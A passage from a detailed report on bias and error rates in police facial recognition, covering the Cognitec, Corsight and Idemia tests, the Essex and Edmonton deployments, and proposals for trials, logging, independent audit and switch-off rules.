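| Black women | 99 | 99 |
| Black men | 4 | 170 |

Black women had about 25 times as many false results as Black men, so the average for all Black volunteers describes neither group well. The ratio between Black and white volunteers is less certain than it looks, because the standard error of the white figure is as large as the figure itself, as would happen if all the white volunteers' false results came from one person. But the gap between Black and white volunteers is far too large to be due to chance.

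Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the disparity in false positives by eliminating them altogether, but it introduced another disparity because the software then missed Black men most often.

A false result in a retrospective search harms someone whose custody photograph is in the database, because that person may become a suspect. In a live or officer-initiated search, it harms the person in front of the camera.

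The number of people harmed also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results, at a threshold of 0.7, for searches with the same mix of ethnicity and sex as arrests in England and Wales. Black women made up about 1 percent of the arrests but 9 percent of the top-ranked false results. White men made up 69 percent of the arrests and 29 percent of the false results, the largest share of any group, even though the software was least likely to confuse them with someone else.

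### A stricter threshold that lasted a month

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned possible matches from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. The public did not see the laboratory's results until December 2025.

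At 25,000 searches a month, the change would have cut the number returning possible matches from 14,000 to 3,500. The missing results included both false and correct matches, so the drop of 10,500 is not a count of good leads lost. Investigators could estimate that loss by rerunning searches from solved cases at both thresholds and counting how often the offender appeared in the results. No such count appears to be public.

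The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold the police now use. The Home Office says that at this threshold the software finds the right person, if that person is in the database, in over 99 percent of searches. In the laboratory's test, only thresholds of about 0.8 or lower achieved that. If the police threshold is in that range, the false result rates in the table are probably a fair guide to the disparity, though not to the absolute numbers. The real database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test, which would produce more false results, while poor CCTV pictures would lower many of the scores.

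A replacement for Cognitec was due for operational testing in early 2026, but as of early December there was no public confirmation that it had taken over. The replacement is probably the algorithm tested in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). The Home Office plans to use that algorithm in a new national matching service and may also make it available for officer-initiated searches. In the evaluation, it found every volunteer and returned no false results across a range of thresholds, so no group did worse than another.

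That is a much better result than Cognitec's on the same volunteers. But the pictures were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and a perfect score cannot show how the software fails when pictures are poor. At a much stricter threshold, the software missed 9.8 percent of Black women and 4.7 percent of Black men. A police force planning to use it on body cameras would need to test it again on pictures from those cameras.

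### Two tests of the Essex cameras

The two independent tests of the Corsight software that Essex Police use gave very different results. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reported that, at the force's threshold of 55, the software correctly identified 89 percent of the people on the watchlist who passed the cameras in the National Physical Laboratory's test, but only about half in the Cambridge researchers' test. The Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past the force's cameras during a live deployment in Chelmsford.

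*Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) reports that in the Cambridge test, the system correctly identified about 10 more Black people than white people for every 100 of each who passed. It also identified men more often than women. The laboratory also found a higher TPIR for Black men (94 percent) than for white men (86 percent), but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

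#### Why the results differ

The force's ethics committee advised it to bring both teams together to explain the difference, according to ecda's minutes. No joint explanation appears to be public, but the test conditions could account for much of the difference. The laboratory ran the software on video recorded on sunny days in 2022. Its volunteers had instructions to walk through the cameras' field of view without looking down at their phones. The Cambridge test took place in February, with the force's own equipment. Even among the laboratory's sunny recordings, the TPIR varied from 84 to 93 percent between deployments.

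The lower TPIR may also help explain the larger racial gap. When a system finds nearly everyone, most correct matches score well above the threshold, so slightly lower scores for one group change few outcomes. When it finds only half, many scores lie close to the threshold, so the same shift changes many more outcomes. If the scores follow a bell curve, the laboratory's gap of about 3 percentage points between Black and white volunteers would grow to about 7 points in a system that found half of the volunteers.

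Chance and attendance probably contributed too. The laboratory's data are compatible with anything from a 1-point advantage for white volunteers to a 7-point advantage for Black ones. More Black volunteers attended on the day with the highest TPIR, which would have raised their average. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* (Wilding and Booth) also cites experts who said the developers may have trained the algorithm too heavily on Black faces.

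#### False alerts too rare to compare

The force's summary of the tests, that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identifications, is more reassuring than the data justify. Four of the six false matches in the Cambridge test involved Black people, who accounted for 23.8 percent of the observations. If the six errors were independent, the probability of at least four involving Black people by chance would be about 3 percent. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the researchers as saying that the imbalance was unlikely to be chance alone, but was "suggestive rather than conclusive".

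The laboratory's seven false alerts at a threshold of 55 came from a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. Its published averages imply that the woman triggered about five of them in ten walks. One person's results cannot establish a pattern for all Black women, and the laboratory says there were too few alerts to reveal a difference between groups. At a threshold of 50, ten people triggered 21 false alerts, and the difference between groups was statistically significant. The false positive identification rate against the full list of 180,000 at this threshold was 1.7 percent for Black volunteers and zero for white volunteers.

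There is therefore likely still a disparity at 55 that the test was too small to detect. In 2025, an academic similarly objected to the Metropolitan Police's claims about its own system, saying the sample was too small to show that new settings had removed bias (The Guardian's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition* (2025)).

A better requirement would put the burden of proof on the system: "For every group, the test shall show with 95 percent confidence that the FPIR is below 1 in 1,000." If 300 people from a group each walk past once and trigger no false alerts, the true rate is probably below 1 percent. If the list used in that test is ten times longer than the one the force will use, the rate in use should be below 0.1 percent. Testing men and women from three ethnic groups would take 1,800 volunteers. That is expensive, but forces that use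 the same software could share the cost.

#### What the laboratory meant by "equitable"

Essex Police say that the laboratory found the system equitable at thresholds of 55, 60 and 65. The laboratory's summary page, *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* (Science & Technology in Policing), instead lists 50, 55 and 63 as the thresholds considered, and reports no significant differences at 55 or 63. The full report mostly reconciles the two accounts. It found the software equitable at 55 and 60, where differences were not significant, and at 61 or higher, including 63 and 65, where there were no false alerts.

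At 50, whether the system counts as equitable depends on the size of the watchlist. The laboratory allowed a significant difference between groups if even the worst-affected group had an FPIR below 1 in 1,000 (0.1 percent). Black women would have an estimated FPIR of 0.267 percent with 18,000 photographs, which fails, and 0.027 percent with 1,800, which passes. A system can therefore be called "equitable" even if one group still has more false alerts, as long as they are rare.

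### Why Essex Police paused and resumed

Essex Police stopped using the cameras on August 26, 2025. The public learned of the pause in March 2026 from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. The force told Computer Weekly (*Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*) that it had paused because the Cambridge study indicated potential bias. Jennings, the officer who authorises the deployments and wrote the equality assessment, also cites three false alerts in the nine days before the pause as a reason.

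The force's website attributes its false alerts to poor photographs, but Jennings's account is more complicated. One photograph was tiny, and the system should have rejected it. Another was of reasonable quality and scored 55.19, just above the threshold. The third was a large image of a missing child in profile, and it scored 75.46 against someone who looked very similar. A threshold of 60 would have prevented the second error but not the third.

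During the pause, the force raised the minimum face size for comparison from 50 to 60 pixels and set a minimum of 100 pixels for watchlist photographs. Corsight said it had changed the algorithm to reduce the disparity in correct identifications. No independent test of that change appears to be public.

The two studies also pointed towards different thresholds. Essex Police say the Cambridge researchers suggested going below 55, and that a lower threshold can reduce bias in correct identifications. The laboratory's results do not support this. The gap in TPIR between Black and white volunteers was 3.2 percentage points at both 55 and 40, and the difference in false alerts was larger at the lower threshold. On the national scientific adviser's advice, the force kept 55, and it resumed deployments in April 2026.

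Keeping the threshold was a sensible way to limit false alerts, but it left the unequal rates of correct identification to be fixed by a software change that outsiders have not checked. The force now plans to review alerts and outcomes by age, sex and ethnicity every quarter.

#### Evidence from the manufacturer

Campaigners had earlier criticised the force for relying on tests of other companies' algorithms. Computer Weekly also reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests facial recognition, had no information to support the accuracy figures Corsight had cited.

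Jennings's assessment still includes figures attributed to NIST. The chance of a false match in a single comparison is given as 0.0011 for Black women and 0.0005 for white women, and the difference of 0.0006 is described there as the lowest of any algorithm tested. The rate for Black women is more than twice the rate for white women, but subtracting one from the other makes the gap look tiny.

With a list of 2,000 photographs, those rates would produce an average of one false match each time a white woman passed a camera and 2.2 each time a Black woman did. The cameras plainly produce far fewer, so the rates must come from a much looser setting than the one in use. A buyer should accept bias results only if they come from the software version, threshold and type of search it will use.

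### Why unequal correct identification matters

It may seem odd to object to a system because it is better at finding wanted people from one group. Everyone it correctly identifies is wanted, and none of them has a right to escape just because the software would have missed someone else.

But suppose 100 Black and 100 white people wanted for similar offences walk past a camera that identifies 56 of the Black people and 46 of the white people. The Black people would then face a higher chance of arrest because of their race. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, made this point to Wilding and Booth and said the difference warranted further investigation. The extra arrests could also make it look as though more Black people were offending, and lead police to send the cameras back to the same places.

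Watchlists also include missing people, and for them the main danger is a missed match. If a system identifies women less often than men, it gives missing women less protection. Police should therefore report the true positive identification rate (TPIR) separately for people they want to arrest and people they want to protect.

### Why the rates cannot all be equal

Equal FPIRs give innocent people from every group the same chance of a false alert each time they pass, and equal TPIRs give people on the list the same chance of being found, whatever their group. A single threshold may not achieve both, because scores can differ between groups in one way for strangers and in another for true matches.

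In the Cognitec results, none of the five thresholds the laboratory reported made both the true positive identification rate (TPIR) and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) equal across the three ethnic groups. At a threshold of 0.8, the TPIR was nearly equal, between 98.7 and 99.4 percent, but the FPIR was about 100 times higher for Asian and Black volunteers than for white ones. At 0.9, the FPIR was zero for all three groups, but the TPIR ranged from 86.9 percent for Black volunteers to 97.9 percent for Asian ones.

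A separate threshold for each group could equalise either the FPIR or the TPIR, but the other would usually still differ. The software would also have to predict each passer-by's race, which would introduce new errors and could amount to unlawful discrimination. It is better to set the same maximum FPIR and minimum TPIR for every group and look for software that meets both.

Even if both rates were equal across groups, an alert could be stronger evidence against one group than another. In the patrol example, where 1 passer-by in 10,000 was on the list, 34 percent of alerts were correct. For a group with 1 in 1,000 on the list, about 84 percent would be correct. An officer who trusted alerts about both groups equally would be wrong far more often about the group with the smaller share of people on the list.

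Equal error rates can also produce unequal numbers of wrongful stops. Suppose a city has 10,000 Black and 10,000 white residents, and patrols scan each Black resident 12 times a year and each white resident three times. At the FPIR of 0.017 percent that the laboratory estimated for Corsight, Black residents would get about 20 false alerts a year and white residents about five. The software would pass a test of equal error rates, so a force also needs to count false alerts per 10,000 residents in each group.

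### Checking watchlists, patrols and officers

Essex Police do not routinely record the ethnicity, age or sex of the people on their watchlists. They say this is because they choose names from crime data and intelligence, without regard to those characteristics. Neutral rules can still produce unequal lists, particularly if police have previously looked harder for offenders in some communities than in others. The Information Commissioner's Office recommends that all forces routinely test for bias, including bias from the makeup of watchlists.

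A force can usefully compare the people it lists with everyone who meets the written criteria. Suppose 200 Black and 800 white people in an area qualify, and the force lists 150 of the Black people and 400 of the white people. It has listed 75 percent of the Black people who qualify and 50 percent of the white people, and should have to explain the difference. A comparison with the general population could not show whether a disparity came from biased selection or from a larger share of one group being wanted.

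The makeup of the watchlist also affects innocent passers-by, because most false matches involve two people from the same group. If a list of 2,000 photographs contained 1,000 of Black people instead of 667, Black passers-by could get up to 50% more false alerts. The requirement could read: "The force shall record the ethnicity, sex and age of everyone on each watchlist, and of everyone who qualified but was left off." The force would then hold more sensitive data, so it should publish only totals.

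A police force can measure where officers use body cameras by logging the time and place of each scan and having people count passers-by at a sample of locations. It should not use the software to classify every face by race. The force can then compare the number of scans in each area with the number of offences of the kind that justified the system. A better algorithm will not correct the imbalance if officers scan one neighbourhood four times as often as another with a similar number of serious offences.

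Officers' responses need to be tested separately because the laboratory's results don't cover what happens after an alert. Essex Police say outcomes from earlier deployments do not indicate any disparity after an alert, an intervention or an arrest, but they had only about 350 correct alerts to analyse. If 50 of these had involved Black people, and about a third of all alerts had led to arrest, a gap in arrest rates of as much as 14 percentage points between them and everyone else could have been due to chance.

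For deployments after the pause, the force's published records list alerts and arrests but not ethnicity. One entry shows an incorrect intervention but no incorrect alert. That could be a typing error, or officers could have approached the wrong person after a correct alert. An audit that counted only false alerts would miss the second kind of mistake.

A force can get clearer evidence from staged encounters. Black and white actors would follow the same script while officers received the same alert, and observers would record whether officers demanded identification, searched the actor, used handcuffs or drew a weapon. Researchers have varied race similarly in studies of simulated shooting decisions. The force can also give reviewers known non-matches from each group and compare how often they wrongly accept them. Officers may behave better when they know someone is watching, so the force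 should compare the results with body-camera recordings of real alerts.

### Whether to use a system that is useful only when biased

Forces objected to the stricter Police National Database threshold because, according to documents quoted by Wilding and Boffey, "a once effective tactic" now returned "results of limited benefit". They argue that a search at the looser setting can identify a rapist whom the stricter one would miss, and that two people check the result before anyone acts on it. That rapist's victim may herself be a Black woman. According to the documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025.

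Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, replied that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". DIGIT reported that the association of police and crime commissioners in England and Wales said the technology had gone into use "without adequate safeguards in place". The face-matching experiments also showed that human review is a weaker safeguard than the police suggest. Wilding and Booth describe a man who was arrested over a burglary in a city he had never visited, after retrospective facial recognition software wrongly matched him with another person of South Asian heritage.

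Much of the disagreement depends on how many more offenders the looser setting identifies and how many of its extra false results get past reviewers in each group. Police could measure both numbers, but they can't infer either from a fall in the number of possible matches. The argument for the looser setting would be much stronger if it identified many more offenders and reviewers removed almost all the false results.

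An intermediate threshold may also reduce bias without making the system ineffective. In the laboratory's test, raising the Cognitec threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 cut false results for Black women from 99 to 12 per 1,000 searches, though the system missed 14 more of the Black women who were in the database. Raising the threshold would probably add more misses with poor street images than it did in the test, but a force should at least test intermediate settings before choosing between a biased system and an ineffective one.

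For a perception aid, the rule should be strict: "If no threshold meets the limits on false and missed matches for every group, the function shall stay off." As a result, officers will miss some wanted people. Unlike an officer on patrol, an investigator looking for a murderer has time to reject false results and find independent evidence. A looser setting could therefore be defensible for such investigations if the force records why it is necessary and publishes the error rates by group.

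## Running a trial and monitoring the system in use

A perception aid can meet its error limits for every group and still do harm once officers act on its alerts. Earlier police trials are a poor model for detecting such harm. University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’* describes a study, co-written by the legal scholar Karen Yeung, of trials in London, South Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020. London and South Wales police ran 79 of these trials between them, looking for people they actually wanted to find. According to the study, the London trials did not try to assess adverse effects, and police trials in Britain and Europe failed to demonstrate clear benefits.

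The police would have had to compare the cameras with an alternative, such as the same number of officers carrying photographs, to show a benefit. Showing harm would have required a record of what happened to people they stopped by mistake. They also could not count the wanted people the cameras missed, because someone who walks past unrecognised leaves no record. The Berlin testers could count misses because their volunteers carried transmitters that recorded when they passed the cameras. But a trial with volunteers cannot show how officers treat a stranger after an alert.

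Independent tests have since measured how often the London and Essex systems miss people, so this part of the criticism is now less serious. The lack of a comparison is still a problem in Essex.

### Five stages

No single trial can answer all these questions, so a force should work through five stages.

| Stage | What it can show | What must be true before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | TPIR and FPIR for each group, using known faces | Both rates meet the limits at the planned threshold and watchlist size, and the legal and privacy reviews are complete |
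| Silent mode | Performance with the force's own cameras, streets and watchlist | Precision and TPIR meet the limits in all the conditions in which officers will use the system |
| Simulator study | How officers react to correct, wrong and absent alerts | Wrong alerts do not increase wrongful stops or mistaken force beyond an agreed limit |
| Limited field trial | Whether ordinary patrols benefit, and how officers treat people after wrong alerts | Patrols with alerts do better than patrols without them, and nothing has happened that requires a shutdown |
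| Continuous monitoring | Whether performance or officers' behaviour changes | The function stays on only while it meets its limits |

Silent mode comes before the simulator because it reveals which wrong alerts officers would receive and how often. The simulator can then reproduce them.

A force should publish the pass mark for each stage before the stage begins. Otherwise it can call almost any result a success. In Nice, one part of the trial used photographs of only eight volunteers, and the city's report still called the trial a success. Even if the system had recognised all eight, its true miss rate could have been almost a third.

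Each new function needs its own trial. For Axon's Approach Alert, a simulator study should test the officer's reaction. A study of Escalation Detection would also have to test the control-room reviewer.

### Silent mode in Edmonton

On December 3, 2025, up to 50 Edmonton officers began using Axon cameras that searched for people on two police lists, one of 6,341 people with cautions and one of 724 people with serious warrants. According to the Edmonton Police Service, face matching ran automatically whenever a camera was actively recording, and officers received no alerts. Specially trained officers were to check the possible matches later. The police said they would delete the still images used for face matching after the test but keep the original video under their usual rules.

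Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* describes the trial as "operator-initiated" facial recognition because an officer has to start the recording. Once recording starts, though, the camera can search the face of any bystander in view. For predicting false alerts, the trial was therefore closer to live facial recognition than to an officer photographing one person.

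CBC News' *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information on Canada-first AI facial recognition* (April 2026) identified the undisclosed supplier of the face-matching software as Corsight, which also supplies Essex Police. The tests of the Essex system are therefore relevant to Edmonton, but they used fixed cameras and may have used a different version of the software.

CBC also reported a "critical fault" that stopped the matching for a week. The police asked for three more weeks in January, but it is unclear whether they got them.

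#### How much a month can show

Suppose each of the 50 officers worked 15 shifts and passed 200 faces in each. At the rates in the patrol example, with about 7,000 faces on the list, the system would have produced about 13 correct alerts and 10 false ones. Those alerts would be enough to expose a badly flawed system, but the margin of error on the precision would be about 20 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 380 alerts, or 16 months at this rate.

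Edmonton probably collected fewer alerts than this, because the cameras searched only while recording and the outage took up about a quarter of the 29 planned days. A force should end silent mode after a set number of alerts, whatever the date.

Kurt Martin of the Edmonton police told the Associated Press that lighting and cold would affect what counted as a successful trial, according to the Daily Herald. But the police do not appear to have published a pass mark. The trial ran only in daylight, so even good results would not justify using the system at night.

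#### Checking the matches and finding the misses

Nobody asks for the person's name in silent mode, so reviewers usually decide from two pictures whether a match is right. They also know that the software chose the pair, which makes people more likely to accept the match. Encounters in which the officer took a name from a document provide stronger evidence. If one of those names is on the watchlist and the system did not flag the person, the force has found a miss. But these encounters are atypical, because someone showing a document is usually close to the camera and facing it.

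A force can measure misses reliably only if it knows who walked past. It should put volunteers on a separate test list and have them pass officers at ordinary distances, by day and by night, as the Cambridge researchers did with actors walking past the fixed cameras in Essex. The volunteers' photographs should be as old as those on the real list. To measure the TPIR to within 5 percentage points, the force needs about 140 independent passes if the true rate is near 90 percent, and almost 400 if it is near 50 percent. It needs that many for each group and each lighting condition it wants to report separately.

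Officers receive no alerts in silent mode, so even a perfect count of matches and misses would not predict how they will react to them. Alerts could also change the error rates. An officer who hopes for a match may turn towards people and hold the camera on them, which would produce different images from those in the trial.

The force should also decide in advance what to do if reviewers discover that an officer spoke to a man wanted for murder and let him go. Ignoring the match would be hard to defend, but acting on every match would turn the test into an ordinary police operation. A reasonable rule is that the force acts only on warrants for the most serious crimes, after someone has confirmed the match with evidence other than the face, and publishes how often it does so.

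#### The dispute over approval

Alberta's information and privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy assessment on December 2, the day before the trial began. According to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*, the police argued that the regulations required them to submit an assessment but not to wait for a response. McLeod replied that the law made no exception for pilots and said the trial could be over before her office finished its review.

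The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the force, had reviewed the project in September 2025. Its chair, Ben Henderson, said the commission had no objections because the trial would only collect data for further assessment. Kate Robertson of Citizen Lab argues that the trial had no legal basis, which Henderson disputes.

Silent mode removes the risk of an immediate wrongful stop, but the system still searches the faces of people who do not know about it. Gideon Christian, a law professor at the University of Calgary, objects that the trial used cameras meant for public oversight of the police to surveil the public. Whoever is right about the regulations, a review that finishes after the trial cannot protect people already scanned. A workable requirement is "Silent mode shall not begin until the privacy regulator has responded to the assessment or a published review period has ended."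 This would delay some trials, but the time limit would stop a slow regulator from blocking one indefinitely.

In April, Henderson said he expected the police to report on the trial before taking further action. A year after the trial began, no report appears to be public. Edmonton has shown that a police force can put face matching on body cameras, but there is no public evidence of how well it worked.

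### A simulator study with officers

A simulator study can show how officers react to alerts without exposing the public to wrong ones. In a study of weapon alerts, a computer should assign each officer at random to one of six groups.

| What the man is holding | What the officer receives | What the group helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | No alert from a working device | Mistaken shots without a warning |
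| Phone | "Possible handgun" | Harm from a wrong alert |
| Phone | "Possible handgun", then a cancellation | Recovery after a correction |
| Gun | No device | The usual response to a gun |
| Gun | No alert from a working device | Danger from a missed gun |
| Gun | "Possible handgun" | Benefit of a correct alert |

Two of the groups facing a gun get no alert, because officers who are used to alerts may take silence as reassurance. To get used to alerts, officers with a device should first complete a series of routine scenes in which alerts are right as often as they were in silent mode. The cancellation should arrive several seconds before the man reaches into his pocket, so officers have a fair chance to use it.

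To test an identification alert, the study can replace the gun and the phone with a wanted man and a look-alike. The main result would then be the share of officers who detain the look-alike with no grounds except the alert. In both versions, researchers should record whether the officer draws, points or fires a weapon. Because some groups receive no alert, they should time each decision from the same moment in the scene, such as when the object first becomes visible.

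To measure recovery, they should record how long after the cancellation the officer lowers the weapon or lets the man go, and whether the officer keeps treating him as a suspect. The people scoring the videos should not hear the earpiece, since knowing about the alert could influence their judgement.

#### How many officers it takes

Let p₁ be the share of officers who shoot the man with the phone when there is no alert, p₂ the share who shoot him after a wrong alert, and p̄ the average of the two. The number of officers needed in each group is:

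n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, which is the risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For a rise from 10 to 20 percent, p̄ is 0.15 and the top of the fraction is about 1.99. Dividing by 0.1², or 0.01, gives 199 officers per group.

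| Mistaken shots without an alert | Mistaken shots after a wrong alert | Officers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 62% | 33 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 10% | 15% | 686 |

The first row uses the results of Taylor's dispatch experiment, in which groups of about 50 were enough because the effect was large. A study that split 50 officers into two groups would reliably detect a rise from 10 percent only if the new rate was at least about 45 percent. If such a study found no significant difference, the force could not conclude that the alerts were safe.

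With 199 officers per group, the three groups facing a phone would need 597 officers in total. Forces that plan to buy the same product could share the work. Each officer could also handle several scenes. If each handled four scenes with a phone, and the correlation between results from the same officer was 0.2, about 80 officers per group would be enough. However, after three scenes with a phone, officers might expect one in the fourth.

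A force that wants evidence of safety should decide the largest increase in the error rate it would accept, then test whether the results rule out a larger one. If 10 percent of officers made the error in each of two groups of 199, the data would rule out an increase of more than about 6 percentage points. That would be enough only if the force had decided it could accept an increase of that size.

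Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, and the officers know that someone is watching, so their error rates may be higher or lower on the street. The difference between two groups' error rates is therefore better evidence than either rate alone.

### A limited field trial

The next stage is to send reviewed alerts to a small number of patrol officers. The force should choose at random which shifts or districts receive them. Randomizing by individual officer would work less well, because an officer who got an alert might radio it to a colleague in the comparison group.

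Both groups should have ordinary staffing and the same briefings about wanted people. The London and Welsh police used large teams of officers who could go after anyone the cameras flagged. A patrol officer rarely has that help, so a trial with extra staff would overstate the system's benefit.

A field trial can measure how long alerts take to arrive, how many the reviewers block and how often officers go beyond "speak only". It is much less able to detect a change in the use of force, which is rare. At the rate among untrained officers in the Chicago trial, 50 officers would use non-lethal force about twice a month between them. Detecting even a doubling would take about 100 officers in each group for six months. Until a police department has that much data, an independent investigator should examine every use of force that follows an alert.

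### Reading a zero in Essex

According to a Corsight announcement reported by Biometric Update, Essex Police scanned 353,000 faces with no false matches in 22 deployments after resuming live facial recognition.

The true rate could still be above zero. If the system falsely matches a share p of the faces it scans, and the scans are independent, the probability of no false match in n scans is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5 percent. That value is about 3 ÷ n, or about 1 in 118,000 for 353,000 scans. At that rate, Essex Police would get a false match about once every seven deployments.

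The scans are not fully independent, because the same shopper may pass the cameras several times and the watchlist changes little during a deployment. A more cautious method treats each deployment as one trial. On that basis, 22 deployments without a false match are compatible with a false match in as many as 1 in 8 deployments.

The 30 alerts that did not lead to an intervention add more uncertainty. Even if all 30 were wrong, the false alert rate would be about 1 in 11,800, well within the College of Policing's suggested limit of 1 in 1,000. The results are therefore good evidence that false alerts are rare at these sites, but they do not apply to a longer watchlist or to body cameras.

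The results since the pause do not show that the system has improved. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reported 61 alerts from 38 earlier deployments, one of them false. It gave an overall accuracy of 99.9997 percent, which implies one error in about 333,000 scans. At that rate, the next 353,000 scans would have about a 35 percent chance of producing no errors, even without any improvement. The earlier run of good results ended with the three false alerts before the pause.

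A figure like 99.9997 percent also counts everyone who passes without an alert as a success, including wanted people whom the system missed. If all 173 recent alerts were correct, a TPIR of 89 percent would mean that the cameras missed about 20 people on the list. At the rate of about 51 percent that the Cambridge researchers measured, they would have missed nearly 170, and the absence of false matches is equally consistent with either rate.

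#### What the arrests show

The deployments led to 143 interventions and 57 arrests. Corsight, citing the force's data, said officers could not have made those interventions with their former methods. That is plausible, since few people could remember hundreds of faces, but the officers might have made other arrests in the same time.

The force could test the claim by choosing 40 suitable days and using the cameras on a random 20 of them. On the other 20, the same number of officers would look for the same people with photographs and local intelligence. The cameras have averaged 2.6 arrests per deployment. If officers without cameras averaged half that, a trial of this size would detect the difference about four times in five, or less often if arrests vary a lot from day to day.

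### Monitoring the system in use

#### What to log

A force cannot investigate a bad stop unless it knows what the officer saw or heard. Essex Police's procedure, last updated in April 2026, is a useful starting point. The operator logs every alert, and officers report the outcome each time they approach someone because of one. After each deployment, the commander must evaluate its effectiveness and safeguards. A body-camera system needs more detail, because there is no operator standing nearby: "For every alert, the system shall record what it showed or played to the officer, when it did so, and what the officer then did."

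In practice, each entry should contain:

- the software version, threshold and watchlist in use, and the score
- the times at which the system captured the face, a reviewer released the alert, the officer received it and anyone withdrew it
- the exact words, sounds and images that reached the officer
- each step the officer took, from doing nothing to speaking, detaining, searching, handcuffing, drawing a weapon or using force
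- how the officer established who the person was, and whether the match was right

The system can fill in the first three items automatically. The officer has to supply most of the rest and may leave out a threat or a search, so an auditor should compare a random sample of entries with the body-camera video.

The log should also flag every case in which officers act on an alert before making further checks. Under Essex policy, an alert alone should not "ordinarily" be enough to arrest or detain someone. But if the person does not cooperate, officers may act first when they honestly believe they need to, and must then make the checks as soon as they can. Shaun Thompson's experience in London shows how easily police can treat an innocent person's refusal as a lack of cooperation. A reviewer should therefore examine every use of this exception, because frequent use would mean that the alert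 has become grounds for detention in practice.

Edmonton's outage shows the need to monitor whether the system is working at all, since an officer gets no alerts whether the camera has stopped matching faces or nobody on the list is nearby. The requirement could be: "At the start of each shift, the camera shall recognise a colleague on a test list, or the device shall show that face matching is off."

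#### Re-testing after changes

Essex Police say Corsight is working on further improvements to its algorithm. A new version may improve average accuracy while making results worse for one group. It may also produce scores on a different scale, so a threshold of 55 no longer has the same effect.

The force should require that "the system shall not run a new software version until that version has passed the same tests as the old one." A tester can check this by trying to install an unapproved version. The National Physical Laboratory tested the Essex software on the footage it had used for the London and South Wales systems, and a laboratory could reuse footage in the same way to compare versions cheaply. The laboratory should keep some of its footage secret and replace it regularly so that manufacturers can't tune their software to the test.

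New cameras need testing too. Axon says Body 5 has better low-light video and 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models, so results from older cameras may not apply to it. Re-testing would delay urgent security fixes, but a force could install a fix immediately if it turned off the alerts until the tests were complete.

#### Independent access

The Essex figures came from the company that sells the software. Essex Police publish figures for their deployments, so outsiders can check the totals but can't tell from them whether a particular match was right. They would need the underlying log to explain the entry that lists an incorrect intervention but no incorrect alert.

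The contract should let an independent evaluator read the full log, run new tests and publish the results without the manufacturer's permission. To protect the people in the data, evaluators can work on the force's premises with the names removed from the records. They should also see the force's own investigations. For example, Essex Police (2026) list an internal assessment of a false alert on October 19, 2024 among the evidence for their equality assessment, along with an academic review by Pete Fussey.

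#### A route for complaints

People can complain about an alert only if they know it occurred. Essex officers normally offer a leaflet to anyone they approach because of an alert. A force using body cameras should adopt a stronger rule: "After any contact that follows an alert, the officer shall give the person a reference number and the address of a complaints body outside the force." If this is unsafe at the time, the force can send the details later.

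Essex Police generally delete personal data from alerts within 24 hours, which protects privacy but could destroy the images before a complainant has found a lawyer. When an alert leads to contact, the force should keep the two images in a sealed file for a few months, open only to the complaints body, and delete them sooner if the person asks. If a complaint is upheld, the force should also correct the watchlist entry so that officers do not stop the same person again.

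#### When to switch it off

The College of Policing's limit of 1 false alert per 1,000 faces is far too loose to help a force decide when to stop. Essex Police scan about 16,000 faces per deployment, so the limit would allow about 16 false alerts each time, but the system now produces only about eight alerts per deployment, true or false. The three false alerts that preceded the 2025 pause would have been far below the limit.

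A better limit is based on the error rate the system has achieved. Suppose a system at a fixed site normally makes one false match in 300,000 scans, and the force pauses it after three false matches in any block of 100,000. If the rate hasn't changed, a given block has about a 1 in 200 chance of triggering a pause. If the rate has become ten times worse, the chance of a pause within the first 100,000 scans is about 65 percent. A patrol system with fewer scans and more errors would need different numbers, which the force can calculate from its silent-mode results.

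Some events should stop the function immediately, without waiting for a pattern:

- an officer uses force on someone because of a wrong alert
- an alert that requires review reaches an officer without it
- the system runs an unapproved software version or watchlist
- the log fails, so that nobody can reconstruct what officers received

The force should be able to turn off one function and leave the camera recording, because the video may be the best evidence of what went wrong. While the function is off, officers would lose correct alerts, which could matter a great deal if an alert concerned a dangerous fugitive. They would still have photographs, briefings and radio checks.

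The senior officer who runs the programme should be able to stop it, but only the police board or council that set the limits should be able to restart it. The approval should also have an end date: "The function shall switch off after 12 months unless the board has published an independent evaluation and voted to renew it." A tester can check the switch-off by setting a test device's clock forward a year.
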